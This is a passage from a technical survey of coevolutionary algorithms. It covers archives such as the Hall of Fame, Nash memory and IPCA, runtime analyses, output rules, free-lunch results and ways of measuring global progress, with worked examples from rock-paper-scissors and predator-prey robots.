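The Hall of Fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in the 1990s, stores the best individual of every generation. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, describe it as one of the oldest and simplest archives. Newcomers play the old champions as well as their contemporaries, so a population that can no longer beat an old champion loses points. But the Hall of Fame does not guarantee progress towards any stated solution concept. De Jong points out that archives of this kind choose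 tests for how well they play, when they should choose them for how informative their results are.

In rock-paper-scissors, the Hall of Fame slows the cycle but never ends it. Suppose the first champion is Rock, and each later champion is the strategy with the highest total score against everyone in the Hall, with ties going to the current champion. Paper takes over after one generation and stays champion for three, because Scissors still loses to the stored Rock. Scissors then leads for six generations, Rock for nine and Paper for twelve.

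Game theorists call this process fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the mix of strategies in the record approaches an equilibrium, provided each champion is the best possible reply to the whole record, which a real search may not find. Convergence is slow here, and after 31 generations the Hall contains 10 Rocks, 15 Papers and 6 Scissors. A designer who wants a mixed strategy could get a rough one by drawing at random from the Hall, whereas a program that returns its latest champion always returns a strategy that can be beaten.

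Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's dominance tournament has a stricter entry rule that admits a newcomer only if it beats every previous member. If Rock and Paper are already members, the tournament rejects Scissors because it loses to Rock. Rock cannot displace Paper either, so the cycle stops with Paper as permanent champion, even though Scissors always beats it.

Rosin's covering competitive algorithm uses the most demanding solution concept, which requires a candidate to be best on every test. It alternates between finding a candidate that beats every stored test and finding a test that beats every stored candidate. This guarantees steady progress if storage is unlimited and an unbeatable candidate exists. It would suit a search for a perfect sorting network. But if one network sorts list 1, another sorts list 3, and none sorts both, the search stalls once the archive holds both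 lists.

### The Nash memory

Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, designed an archive for Nash equilibrium in symmetric zero-sum games. It has an active set, which contains the strategies in the current mixture, and a reserve, which contains strategies that used to be active. Each update has three steps:

1. Play the newcomers against the current mixture and admit those that win on average.
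2. Pool the admitted newcomers with the active set and the reserve, and compute an equilibrium of the game restricted to this pool.
3. Put the strategies that the equilibrium uses into the active set, and the others into the reserve.

In rock-paper-scissors, with the strategies arriving in that order, the memory develops as follows.

| Newcomer | Pool | New mixture | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Rock | Empty |
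| Paper | Rock, Paper | Paper | Rock |
| Scissors | Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | Empty |

When Paper arrives, Rock drops out of the mixture, but the memory keeps it in reserve. The pool therefore contains all three strategies when Scissors arrives, and the equilibrium is the equal mixture, which nothing beats. If the memory had discarded Rock, the pool would contain only Paper and Scissors, the equilibrium would be Scissors alone, and the next Rock would start the cycle again.

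After each update, the mixture does not lose on average to any strategy in the pool, but it may lose to strategies that the memory rejected. If the generator produces Paper first and Rock second, Rock loses to Paper and is not added. Scissors then beats Paper and becomes the answer, even though the search has already produced Rock, which beats Scissors. The memory recovers only if the generator produces Rock again, which is one reason why the generator has to keep producing varied strategies.

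Ficici and Pollack compared their Nash memory with the Hall of Fame and the dominance tournament on the intransitive numbers game, in which a population can get worse while winning every contest. The search evolved challengers for 30 generations at a time before offering them to the memory. The Nash memory did better than both. The test favoured the Nash memory, which was designed to handle the cycles common in this game.

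The computation needed to find an equilibrium depends partly on the type of game. In zero-sum games, linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds an equilibrium of the pool efficiently, but all the pool's members must first play each other. In games where the players' interests are not strictly opposed, equilibria are much harder to compute, and the pool may have many of them.

*The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended the guarantee to games in which the two sides have different strategies. This version keeps an active set and a reserve for each side and solves the game between the two pools. In the valve example, where the engineers' answer went from B to A and back to B, the memory would hold B in reserve while A was in use. If it had discarded B, the engineers would have had nothing better than A when the saboteur discovered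 t3.

If the program decides when to update the two mixtures by adding the two newcomers' gains, it can miss an improvement. Suppose the saboteur's new kind of damage takes 3 more buildings from the engineers, while the engineers' new placement would lose them 5 more. The sum is 3 − 5 = −2, which suggests that nothing needs to change, even though the saboteur has an improvement. The sum is a safe test if each newcomer is the best available reply to the other side's mixture, because neither can then do worse than the strategies already in use. Otherwise the program should test the two separately. Oliehoek, Savani and Gallego later applied the parallel memory to adversarial neural networks, where it converges to an equilibrium among the strategies that limited computing resources can find.

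### Which tests are worth keeping

An archive for the Pareto-optimal set needs enough tests to tell which candidates dominate which. De Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, showed how to choose them, using Ficici's notion of a distinction. A test t distinguishes candidate a from candidate b if

M(a, t) > M(b, t).

A set of tests is complete for a group of candidates if it makes every distinction between them that any possible test makes.

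A complete set gives the same dominance relations as all the tests together. Candidate a dominates b when b does better than a on no test and a does better than b on at least one. If either candidate does better than the other on any test, the complete set contains a test on which it also does better, so each condition holds for the complete set exactly when it holds for all the tests.

In the example below, 1 means that the candidate passes and 0 that it fails.

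| Candidate | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A dominates B, and C is incomparable with both. Tests t4 and t5 make no distinctions, and t6 makes the same ones as t1, so t1, t2 and t3 form a complete set. If only t2 and t3 were kept, C would appear to dominate B, because only t1 and t6 favour B over C.

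A complete set of tests for n candidates never needs more than n(n − 1) tests, however many exist, because there are at most n(n − 1) distinctions to preserve. For 100 candidates the limit is 9,900, but far fewer are usually enough because one test can make many distinctions. For example, a pass-or-fail test that half of the 100 candidates pass makes 2,500. A set that is complete for the current candidates may not be complete once new ones arrive, so the algorithm has to keep searching for informative tests.

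This evaluation, which De Jong and Pollack call ideal, is ideal only for Pareto comparison. A designer who wants the highest expected outcome cannot average over a complete set, because the set preserves which distinctions exist but not how often each occurs. For example, B passes three of the six tests and C passes two, but they tie at one pass each on the complete set of t1, t2 and t3.

Their theorem also links the tests to the qualities the designer cares about. It assumes that whenever one candidate is better than another in some quality, at least one possible test shows it, and that no test shows a false advantage. The first assumption would fail if, for example, no simulated damage lasted long enough for rust to matter. A water company then couldn't tell a durable valve from one that rusts, even with a complete set of tests.

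Rewarding distinctions can help a generator even when the goal is an average. Yo and de Jong compared four scoring rules in experiments on rows of nine cells. The best rule scored both candidates and tests, giving 70 per cent of the weight to an individual's average score and 30 per cent to the distinctions it made, with extra credit for distinctions that few others made. Over ten runs, it produced candidates that passed more of the 512 possible tests than those produced by plain averaging.

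### An archive for the Pareto set

De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, or IPCA, keeps a set of candidates and a set of tests. In each round it does the following:

1. It removes any stored candidate that another one dominates on the stored tests.
2. It adds those new tests that are needed to show that a new candidate deserves a place, or that expose a weakness in a new candidate that no stored test defeats.
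3. It admits each new candidate that no stored candidate dominates or matches on every stored test.

The archive never removes a test. De Jong gives an example of why removing one could be dangerous, even when doing so seems sensible. A stored candidate passes test P and fails test Q, and the archive drops P because it looks too easy to be worth keeping. A newcomer then arrives that passes Q and fails P. Without P, the newcomer appears to dominate the stored candidate and replaces it. The archive has now lost its candidate that passes P, with no sign that anything went wrong.

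De Jong defines progress by the combinations of tests that a single candidate can pass, and proves that the set of combinations covered by IPCA's archive only grows. A candidate leaves only when another does at least as well on every stored test, so the replacement passes every combination the old one did. A newcomer enters only if no stored candidate passes all the tests the newcomer passes, so it adds a combination. The proof assumes tests are pass-or-fail and that a candidate always gets the same result on the same test. With noisy tests, a lucky newcomer could push out a better candidate. If there are finitely many candidates and tests, and the generator has some chance of producing each of them, the archive eventually reaches the Pareto set, with one representative for each pattern of results.

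De Jong tested IPCA on a version of the numbers game in which candidates are lists of three numbers and each test checks only one of them. Mutation lowered numbers more often than it raised them, and the game rounded every number down to a multiple of 0.25. Since a single mutation could add at most 0.1, many improvements had no effect on test results until several had accumulated. Over 50 runs of 10,000 generations, IPCA steadily raised the candidates' lowest number. With the same generator but no archive, the candidates got worse, which is good evidence that the archive caused the progress.

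IPCA's results against DELPHI, an earlier algorithm based on the idea of complete tests, were more mixed. DELPHI improved faster than IPCA when the game did not round the numbers. It failed when the game did round them, because it replaces a candidate only with one that dominates it and so never accepted the intermediate steps. IPCA can explore more widely because it accepts a newcomer that differs in a useful way, even if the newcomer does not dominate an existing candidate. However, IPCA's archive of tests grew throughout the runs, while its set of candidates stayed small.

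### An archive for the expected outcome

De Jong's MaxSolve is designed to find candidates with the maximum expected outcome. It counts the tests that each candidate passes and keeps the candidates with the highest counts, up to a chosen number, along with the tests that at least one of those candidates passes. Keeping both prevents the highest count from falling.

A small archive can still keep the wrong candidate. Suppose MaxSolve has room for one candidate and holds Y, along with tests 1, 2 and 3, all of which Y passes. Candidate Z arrives with tests 4 and 5 and passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5. Z passes four tests to Y's three, so it replaces Y, and MaxSolve drops test 1 because Z fails it. Later the generator produces Y again, together with tests 6 and 7, which Y passes and Z fails. Y now passes tests 2, 3, 6 and 7, which only ties with Z. Over all seven tests, Y would have won 5 to 4. With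 room for two candidates, the archive would have kept Y and test 1 from the start.

This happens because the archive's tests are the ones that its own candidates pass, so they are not a fair sample of all tests and give those candidates an advantage over newcomers. A designer can reduce the problem by using a separate, randomly drawn set of tests to choose among the archived candidates.

De Jong compared MaxSolve with IPCA on a test problem and found MaxSolve more efficient for a range of parameter values. This does not make it better at finding a Pareto set. IPCA has to keep a candidate that passes only one test if no other candidate passes that test, while MaxSolve may drop it once others pass more tests. Dropping it saves effort if the designer wants the best average, but loses one of the trade-offs if the designer wants to see them all.

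### When the archive must stay small

Limiting an archive's size usually removes its guarantee of steady progress. De Jong notes that the Nash memory loses this guarantee if its reserve has a fixed size, because the program may have to discard a strategy that it will need later. In rock-paper-scissors, the cycle returns if the reserve has no room for Rock.

For the Pareto set, de Jong proposed keeping candidates in layers. The first layer contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the second contains those that would be undominated without the first layer, and so on. A layered archive keeps a chosen number of layers and the tests needed to separate neighbouring candidates. But de Jong proved that no fixed number of layers is enough. His argument for two layers is as follows.

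| Arrivals | Candidates kept | Tests kept |
|---|---|---|
| L1 passes nothing, L2 passes T1, L3 passes T1 and T2 | L2, L3 | T2 |
| L4 passes T2 and T3 but fails T1 | L3, L4 | T3 |
| L5 passes T3 and T4 but fails T1 | L4, L5 | T4 |

Once L1 is gone, both remaining candidates pass T1, so T1 no longer distinguishes between them and the archive drops it. Later candidates can then fail T1 unnoticed. By the last row, no stored candidate passes T1, and a third layer would only delay this loss.

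The layered archive, LAPCA, nevertheless made sustained progress with small archives in de Jong's experiments. Jaśkowski and Krawiec got different results. They ran several archives on versions of the same numbers game with lists of two, three and five numbers, giving each run a million interactions. The table shows the average number of generations each archive completed over ten runs.

| Archive | Two numbers | Three numbers | Five numbers |
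|---|---|---|---|
| IPCA | 408 | 344 | 345 |
| LAPCA, 3 layers | 915 | 381 | 105 |
| LAPCA, 5 layers | 763 | 133 | 59 |
| LAPCA, 10 layers | 488 | 51 | 41 |
| COSA | 981 | 928 | 706 |

LAPCA limits the number of layers but not the number of candidates in each. With five numbers, many candidates were incomparable, so the layers grew, and ten-layer LAPCA used about 24,000 interactions per generation. With three numbers, IPCA reached higher values than any version of LAPCA, contrary to de Jong's earlier findings. Jaśkowski and Krawiec suspect the results differ because their generator didn't recombine parents, while de Jong's did. With five numbers, neither method made substantial progress on the candidates' lowest number.

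COSA, the Coordinate System Archive that Jaśkowski and Krawiec proposed, did best throughout. It groups tests that seem to measure the same skill at increasing levels of difficulty and keeps one from each group, plus a few that separate the stored candidates. Its archives stayed almost constant in size, so it had more interactions left for new generations. The numbers game suits this approach because it consists of a few separate skills. Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open whether many practical problems have this structure.

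### How long the search takes

Even with an archive's guarantee, a search can take impractically long. Runtime analysis addresses this by proving how the number of interactions grows with the size of the problem. *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (Lehre, 2022) took a first step for algorithms with two competing populations. The designer expresses the solution concept as a set of target pairs, such as the pure Nash equilibria, and the runtime is the number of interactions until the two populations first contain both members of a target pair.

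Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, selects by pairwise dominance. It draws two pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), at random from the populations. It chooses the first pair as parents if x₁ does at least as well as x₂ against y₁, and y₁ does at least as well as y₂ against x₁. Otherwise it chooses the second pair. It then mutates both parents and repeats these steps until the next generation is full.

He analysed the algorithm on a maximin problem called Bilinear, in which each player's strategy is a string of n bits and the payoff depends on the number of ones in each string. With suitable settings, the expected runtime is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of n. With other settings, the runtime is exponential with overwhelming probability. Above a certain mutation rate, PDCoEA needs exponential time on any problem, because mutation destroys good strategies faster than selection can copy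 them.

The proof divides the route to the target into levels. It requires the algorithm to have some chance of producing a pair at the next level, such pairs to multiply by at least a certain factor once they appear, and the population to be large enough that they don't die out by chance. These conditions must be checked separately for each game, so success on Bilinear does not imply success on other games.

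In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) study impartial games, in which two players alternate, the available moves depend only on the position, and a player who cannot move loses. An earlier result of theirs gives a runtime bound of n^O(s) for every impartial game, where n is the number of positions and s is a property of the game's structure. For many games s is constant, but the bound is far higher than the runtimes seen in practice.

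They obtained a much tighter bound for one game, Reciprocal LeadingOnes. In each of its n rounds, the challenger asks one of two questions and the responder gives one of two answers. The players swap roles only after a wrong answer, and whoever is the responder at the end wins. A perfect strategy answers all 2n questions correctly, although only n of them come up in a single game.

Benford and Lehre's algorithm, Tournament UMDA, stores a probability for each possible choice instead of mutating individuals in the usual way. It draws pairs of strategies from these probabilities, plays them against each other, and moves the probabilities towards the winners' choices. A small random disturbance, strongest where no choice is clearly favoured, keeps it from settling on a choice too early. Benford and Lehre proved that with high probability it finds a perfect strategy within O(n² log³ n) games,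 compared with an earlier bound of O(n⁵ log² n). They also proved that it needs at least n² log n games, which leaves little room for improvement under the theorem's assumptions.

Those assumptions are demanding. The game must be sufficiently long, the strength of the disturbance may be at most 1/600, and the population must then exceed n log n by a factor of more than 100 billion. The theorem therefore describes how the effort grows but does not help in choosing a population size. In the experiments, populations of 100 to 10,000 were enough, with a disturbance of 0.05. The algorithm needed about 55,000 games on average, compared with 106,000 without the disturbance. Most of the other coevolutionary algorithms tested on six small games needed millions of games or failed to find a perfect strategy.

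The same paper proves that random opponents are not an adequate substitute. For at least one version of the game, an evolutionary algorithm that scores strategies only against opponents drawn uniformly at random has at most a 2^(−n/8) chance of finding a perfect strategy within 2^(n/8) evaluations. With n = 400 rounds, the algorithm would almost certainly need more than 10¹⁵ evaluations.

This follows from the rules of the game. Suppose a strategy makes one mistake with 30 rounds left and is otherwise perfect. It becomes the challenger, and it loses only if its opponent answers all 30 remaining questions correctly. A random opponent does so about once in a billion games, so the mistake hardly affects the score. A coevolved opponent that has mastered those last 30 rounds wins every time the strategy makes the mistake. The slow search is a failure only if the designer wants a perfect strategy,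 because the flaw barely matters when the goal is the highest expected outcome against random opponents.

### Keeping an equilibrium without an archive

Lehre's runtime measures only the time until the target first appears, and the next generation may lose it. Benford and Lehre study when an algorithm without an archive will keep a strict Nash equilibrium, in which a player who switches strategy alone always does worse. They call an algorithm γ-stable if, once equilibrium pairs make up a share γ of all pairs from the two populations, their share is overwhelmingly likely to stay above γ for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

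Whether this happens depends on q, the probability that mutation leaves a selected pair unchanged. For games with a single strict equilibrium, PDCoEA is γ-stable if

q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)².

The condition is easiest to satisfy at γ = 9/16, for example when three quarters of each population play their equilibrium strategy. Mutation must then leave at least 79 per cent of pairs unchanged. If mutation flips each bit of a long string independently, this allows an average of at most about 0.12 flips per string. A common setting in evolutionary computing is an average of one flip per string, which leaves about 14 per cent of pairs unchanged. Another of their theorems shows that PDCoEA quickly loses almost every copy of the equilibrium whenever q is below 25 per cent and the strings and populations are large enough. With the common setting, the algorithm could therefore find the equilibrium and then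 lose it.

Stronger selection tolerates more mutation. Benford and Lehre also analysed an algorithm that draws k candidates, scores each by its worst result against ℓ random opponents, and keeps the best. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy wins this tournament whenever it is among the candidates and the opponent's equilibrium strategy is among the opponents. The resulting condition is

q > γ / [(1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ)(1 − (1 − γ)ˡ)],

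where the exponent l stands for ℓ. With k = ℓ = 10, the algorithm can maintain a 10 per cent share of equilibrium pairs even if mutation leaves only 24 per cent unchanged. But each selected pair takes 200 interactions, compared with three for PDCoEA. Using the worst result also avoids computing a mixed equilibrium at every step, which can be very expensive.

Benford and Lehre tested the theory on three zero-sum games, using populations of 10,000 and 25 runs for each combination of γ and q. In every game, the boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium fell between the limits they had proved. The position of this boundary varied from game to game, so a designer who knows more about the game may be able to use a higher mutation rate than the general condition allows.

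An algorithm that finds an equilibrium may not keep it. For PDCoEA on general games with one strict equilibrium, the guarantee starts only when more than a quarter of all pairs are equilibrium pairs, but a newly discovered equilibrium may exist in a single copy. Benford and Lehre describe how to design algorithms that reliably multiply that first copy as an open problem. An archive avoids the problem by storing the copy, provided the program can detect that it is worth storing.

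The retention results do not cover rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium is mixed and therefore not strict. Under selection alone, a population keeps circling around that mixture, so a designer who wants the equilibrium needs a memory that stores its probabilities explicitly.

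## Choosing which result to return and testing it against the goal

A program may store the right mixture in its archive and still return a wrong answer, for example if it outputs the top scorer of the final generation. Popovici therefore separates the part of an algorithm that selects which candidate to run on which test next from the output rule, which determines what to return given the results so far.

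Suppose a search for valve placements has recorded every result for placements A to D, and its final damage population is 40 per cent t1 and 60 per cent t3. The answer it returns depends on the output rule.

| Output rule | Returns | Average over the three kinds of damage | Score against the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer of the last generation | C | 3.67 | 0 |
| Best average over all recorded damage | A | 6.67 | 0 |
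| Best worst score | B | 4 | 4 |
| Mixture stored in a Nash memory | A 9/19, C 10/19 | 5.09 | 4.74 on average |

Each of the last three rules matches a solution concept that a designer might want. The first rule returns whichever placement suits the damage that was common when the program stopped, and it might have returned A if the program had run for a few more generations.

Returning the individual with the highest score ever recorded is no safer, because scores from different generations are not comparable. A predator robot may hold the record because it met unusually slow prey. A high score can also be due to luck. If 100 candidates each pass half of all possible tests, and each meets ten tests at random, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one passes nine or more. The program would return that candidate even though it is no better than the others. A common precaution, which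 Popovici compares to validation in machine learning, is to test the leading candidates again and choose among them on the new results.

### Why the choice of champion matters on average

Under the no-free-lunch theorem for ordinary optimisation, any two search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided they never repeat an evaluation and are judged only by the values they find. Wolpert and Macready showed in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that this no longer holds when an algorithm trains a champion for a later contest. They judge the champion by its payoff against the opponent's reply that is worst for it, so the intended solution concept is maximin. The champion's score therefore depends partly on replies that the algorithm never tried.

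The smallest example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of either 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 possible problems. Suppose training shows that move 1 earns 1/2 against one reply and move 2 earns 1 against the same reply. In all four problems that fit these results, the worst payoff of move 1 is 1/2. The worst payoff of move 2 is 1/2 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so it averages 3/4. Two programs that search identically will therefore differ in average performance if one returns move 2 and the other returns move 1.

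For payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1, with all problems equally likely, Wolpert and Macready give the expected worst payoff of a move as

[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹] / (n + 1),

where r is the lowest payoff seen so far and n is the number of replies not yet tried. For a move that has met no replies, r is 1. The table applies the formula to four moves that each have five possible replies.

| Move | Replies tried | Lowest payoff seen | Expected worst payoff |
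|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Q | 5 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| R | 5 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S | 0 | – | 0.17 |

A program that returns the move with the highest minimum so far would choose P, whose high minimum comes from a single trial. Q is the better choice. If only R and S were available, the program should return S, which it has never tested, because R is already known to be poor.

The choice of which trials to run also affects the result. Suppose there are ten moves with ten replies each, and enough time for ten trials. Trying all ten replies to one move gives an average worst payoff of 0.123, provided the program then chooses its champion by the formula. Trying one reply to each of the ten moves gives 0.100, and choosing without any trials gives 0.091. The first search is better on average, but not always. Wolpert and Macready estimate that it does at least as well as the second on more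 than 60 per cent of problems.

Some of the advantage over random search comes from skipping useless trials. Once a program has found the worst payoff of one move, it can drop any other move that has already earned less, since testing that move against more replies cannot raise its minimum.

The theorem's average treats every table of payoffs as equally likely, including tables in which payoffs follow no pattern. Real problems are more regular. For example, a robot that escapes nine predators will probably escape a tenth. The result proves that output rules can differ even when the designer knows nothing about the problem, but it doesn't identify the best rule for robots or water networks. It also requires a champion. Wolpert and Macready argue that the original theorem still holds for typical coevolution in biology, where no species picks a representative to be judged afterwards.

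### Free lunches and solution concepts

Service argues that output rules can differ in performance under any solution concept. Suppose a search has evaluated every interaction. If one output rule then always returns a correct solution and another never does, the first is better on every problem, whatever search was used. To compare searches, one has to use the same output rule for each and check whether some give it more useful results than others.

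Whether there is a free lunch may depend on the solution concept, so Service and Tauritz classify algorithms by the concept they pursue and compare their outputs using the weak preference relation. A combination of concept and output rule has no free lunch if, for any two searches, the possible problems can be paired so that the first search does as well on each problem as the second does on its partner. Weak preference is rather coarse for some goals. Service notes that under maximin, one candidate can have a higher worst score than another without ranking above it in weak preference.

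Service and Tauritz (2009), in *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution*, proved that free lunches exist when the goal is the Pareto-optimal set. Traditional multi-objective algorithms evaluate each candidate on every objective, but a coevolutionary algorithm can evaluate one outcome at a time. Suppose there are 100 tests, and candidate a scores higher than b on the first while b scores higher than a on the second. These four outcomes certify that neither candidate dominates the other, so the algorithm needs 4 interactions instead of 200. Service and Tauritz use such certificates to construct an algorithm that does better on average than every traditional multi-objective algorithm in this setting.

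### What the best output rule costs

For maximum expected outcome, the usual output rule returns the candidate with the best average on the tests it has met. Suppose there are 100 pass-or-fail tests. One candidate has passed its only test and another has passed nine out of ten, so the usual rule returns the first. If all problems are equally likely, each untried test counts as half a pass. The expected totals are then

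1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 and 9 + 90 × 0.5 = 54,

and the second candidate is the better choice. Popovici calls an output rule optimal if it always returns the candidate with the best expected value calculated in this way. For expected outcome such a rule is cheap, because the program only has to keep a running total for each candidate. It does need to know the average of the possible outcomes, which is obvious for pass-or-fail tests but may not be for litres of water.

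The same reasoning can guide the search. In one of Popovici's examples, three candidates face two tests, each of which gives a penalty of 0 or 1. The first candidate has just received a penalty of 1. If the program has one interaction left, giving that candidate its other test leads to an expected total penalty of 1 for the candidate returned. Testing a new candidate instead lowers this to 0.75.

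She also reports that under these assumptions it makes no difference which untried test a candidate meets next. This is a reason to be careful with the theory, because the case for evolving tests is that some are more informative than others. Treating all problems as equally likely removes the regularities that coevolution tries to exploit. The optimal rule is still a sensible guard against trusting a candidate that has met very few tests.

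Computing expected values can take much more computation for other concepts, including maximin. Popovici, Winston and Bucci examined whether optimal rules are usable in practice in *On the practicality of optimal output mechanisms for co-optimization algorithms*. In a later summary of this work, Popovici points out that the program only needs to know which candidate's expected value is higher, and can sometimes determine this without computing either value. In Wolpert and Macready's formula, for example, a move with a higher minimum and fewer untried replies always has the higher expected worst payoff.

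### Local, historical and global progress

A good output rule picks the best of what the search has found, but the designer also wants to know whether the search has found anything good. Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, blames much of the confusion on researchers who treat three kinds of progress as one:

- Local progress is better performance against current opponents.
- Historical progress is better performance against opponents from earlier generations.
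- Global progress is better performance against the whole space of possible opponents.

Historical progress does not imply global progress. If a population has only ever contained Rock and Paper, Paper has never lost to an ancestor, but it loses to Scissors. Simione and Nolfi describe a similar pattern in experiments from 1998, in which predator and prey robots evolved against a full Hall of Fame. The robots kept improving against the stored opponents but were less effective than robots from an algorithm with no archive.

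Miconi compares mistaking historical progress for global progress to using a training set as a test set in machine learning. The comparison applies to some popular charts, such as the master tournament, which plays the robots of each generation against opponents from every other generation of the same run. Earlier opponents shaped the robots being tested, directly or through the robots' ancestors. Later opponents are new to those robots, but they descend from opponents the robots have already met and may share those opponents' weaknesses. Opponents from independent runs are a better test, and Miconi's doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), proposes cross-validating runs to get from historical to global progress.

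Each of the three kinds of progress corresponds to a single solution concept only after the designer decides how to combine the results. The average result against opponents from independent runs estimates expected outcome, with each opponent weighted by how often the runs produce it. The lowest result against the same opponents gives an upper limit on the maximin score, because an untested opponent may produce a lower result. Comparing two candidates test by test can show that neither dominates the other. Playing against old champions helps detect forgetting, but it measures expected outcome only if those champions resemble the opponents the designer expects.

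### Correlation with external fitness

Edwin de Jong's objective fitness correlation measures how well a scoring rule evaluates a whole population by correlating the individuals' internal and external fitness. It ranges from 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship to −1 for a perfect decreasing one. The three sorting networks introduced at the start had external scores of 2, 3 and 1. Their internal scores on lists 1 and 2 were 2, 1 and 1, giving a correlation of 0. On lists 3 and 4, their internal scores would have been 0, 2 and 0, giving a correlation of 0.87.

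A high correlation between internal and external scores doesn't guarantee that the program returns the best candidate. Suppose five candidates have external scores of 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, and internal scores of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 9. The correlation is 0.99, but a program that returns the candidate with the highest internal score returns the second-best by external score. Which external score to use depends on the intended solution concept. A designer who wants the best worst case should correlate internal fitness with each candidate's worst score, not its average.

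Yo and de Jong applied the measure to the four scoring rules they compared on the nine-cell problem. Ranking the rules by external fitness gave a similar order to ranking them by the correlation, which suggests that more accurate evaluation is associated with better results on this problem.

Scoring a candidate on all 512 tests gives a correlation of 1 by definition, but scoring it on only 64 takes an eighth of the computation, so the algorithm can examine eight times as many candidates. This probably explains why coevolution did better than exhaustive testing there.

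Exhaustive testing may have done better than coevolution on the other problem, detecting an odd number of ones, because partial solutions are hard to recognise. A rule that ignores even one bit is right on exactly half of all strings, however it treats the others, so differences between imperfect candidates may be too small to show up reliably in a sample of tests. Two problems are too few to establish when coevolution is worth using, but they show that it doesn't always beat exhaustive testing.

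### Two comparisons with competing robots

Nobody can run every possible test on robots that chase and flee from each other, so Simione and Nolfi's generalist algorithm also tests robots against opponents they did not train against. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents, chosen to be strong and to differ in which robots can beat them. The algorithm then ranks the original 80 and the ten evolved robots against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80. This is likely to remove a robot that has improved only against its ten training opponents.

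They compared this method with a simplified version that didn't deliberately vary the opponents or give extra credit for beating strong ones, and with a plain algorithm that set no opponents aside. Each method had five runs of 150,000 generations. To measure global progress, they tested robots from different stages against opponents from the final generation.

By this measure, predators made progress until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000 with the generalist algorithm, compared with 90,000 and 110,000 with the simplified version. The plain algorithm showed no global progress, apart from one significant result among many comparisons, which could easily be chance. In direct contests, predators and prey from the generalist algorithm also outperformed those from the other two.

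Progress was slower than these dates may suggest. Generalist predators from generation 140,000 were significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With five runs, the study could have missed modest improvements. The final-generation opponents also came from the same evolutionary process, so they tested global progress less well than independent opponents would have.

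*Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, by Nolfi and Pagliuca, compared four methods with ten runs each and the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps per run:

- Archive draws opponents at random from a Hall of Fame.
- MaxSolve\*, a variant of de Jong's MaxSolve, limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and removes dominated ones.
- Archive\* lets ten populations contribute to one shared archive.
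- Generalist is a new version of the 2019 algorithm, with no archive.

Nolfi and Pagliuca took one champion predator and one champion prey from each run and tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey. In each trial, the prey's score was the fraction of the trial that passed before it was caught, and the predator's score was the remaining fraction.

| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
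|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| MaxSolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist was significantly better than each of the other three methods for both predators and prey, and Archive\* was significantly better than Archive. All four methods made progress over the long term, but only Generalist improved in every phase of the run, while the others had occasional setbacks.

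This is good evidence that Generalist produced better robots under these conditions, since three quarters of the opponents came from other methods, but it is weaker evidence about why. Archive and MaxSolve\* evolved a single parent on each side, Archive\* evolved ten, and Generalist kept 80. Methods with more parents ranked higher, so some of Generalist's advantage may come from having more varied robots rather than from filtering out narrow improvements. The 2019 comparison with the plain algorithm is better evidence about the cause because both methods kept populations of 80.

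Both studies aimed to maximize expected outcome, so their results shouldn't be read as support for a different goal. One Generalist predator is generally effective, but a particular prey moves back and forth in a way that makes it spin harmlessly on the spot. This weakness barely lowers the predator's average over 40 prey, but it could be decisive under maximin or against an opponent free to copy the trick. Neither study computed an equilibrium or a Pareto set, so they don't show which method would be best for finding one.

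### A routine for checking the answer

A designer can check a program in three stages, starting with a problem small enough to solve exactly.

A designer can check the complete program, including its output rule, on a small instance by listing all the candidates and tests, working out the correct answer directly, and running the program many times. In rock-paper-scissors, a program meant to find a Nash equilibrium should return each strategy with a probability of about one third. A program that returns its latest champion will fail however long it runs. The small instance should contain the difficulty that matters in the real problem. The four valve placements are useful because the average, the worst case and the equilibrium all give different answers. Almost any output rule would pass on a problem where one candidate is best on every test. Success on a small instance doesn't guarantee success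 on a large one, but the check can reveal an unsuitable output rule with little computation.

The designer holds out some tests from both the search and the choice of champion. For competitive problems, these should include opponents from independent runs and preferably from other algorithms. If the goal is expected outcome, the designer should either include opponents in the proportions expected in use or weight their results to match.

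Popovici stresses that a final test set gives an unbiased estimate only if the designer uses it once. The opponents that Generalist uses to filter its robots cannot serve as this test set, because they affect which robots survive. The set also has to be large enough. In the 2025 experiment, scores varied between pairings with a standard deviation of about 0.4. A champion's average over 40 independent opponents would therefore have a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.05 between two champions would be weak evidence that one is better.

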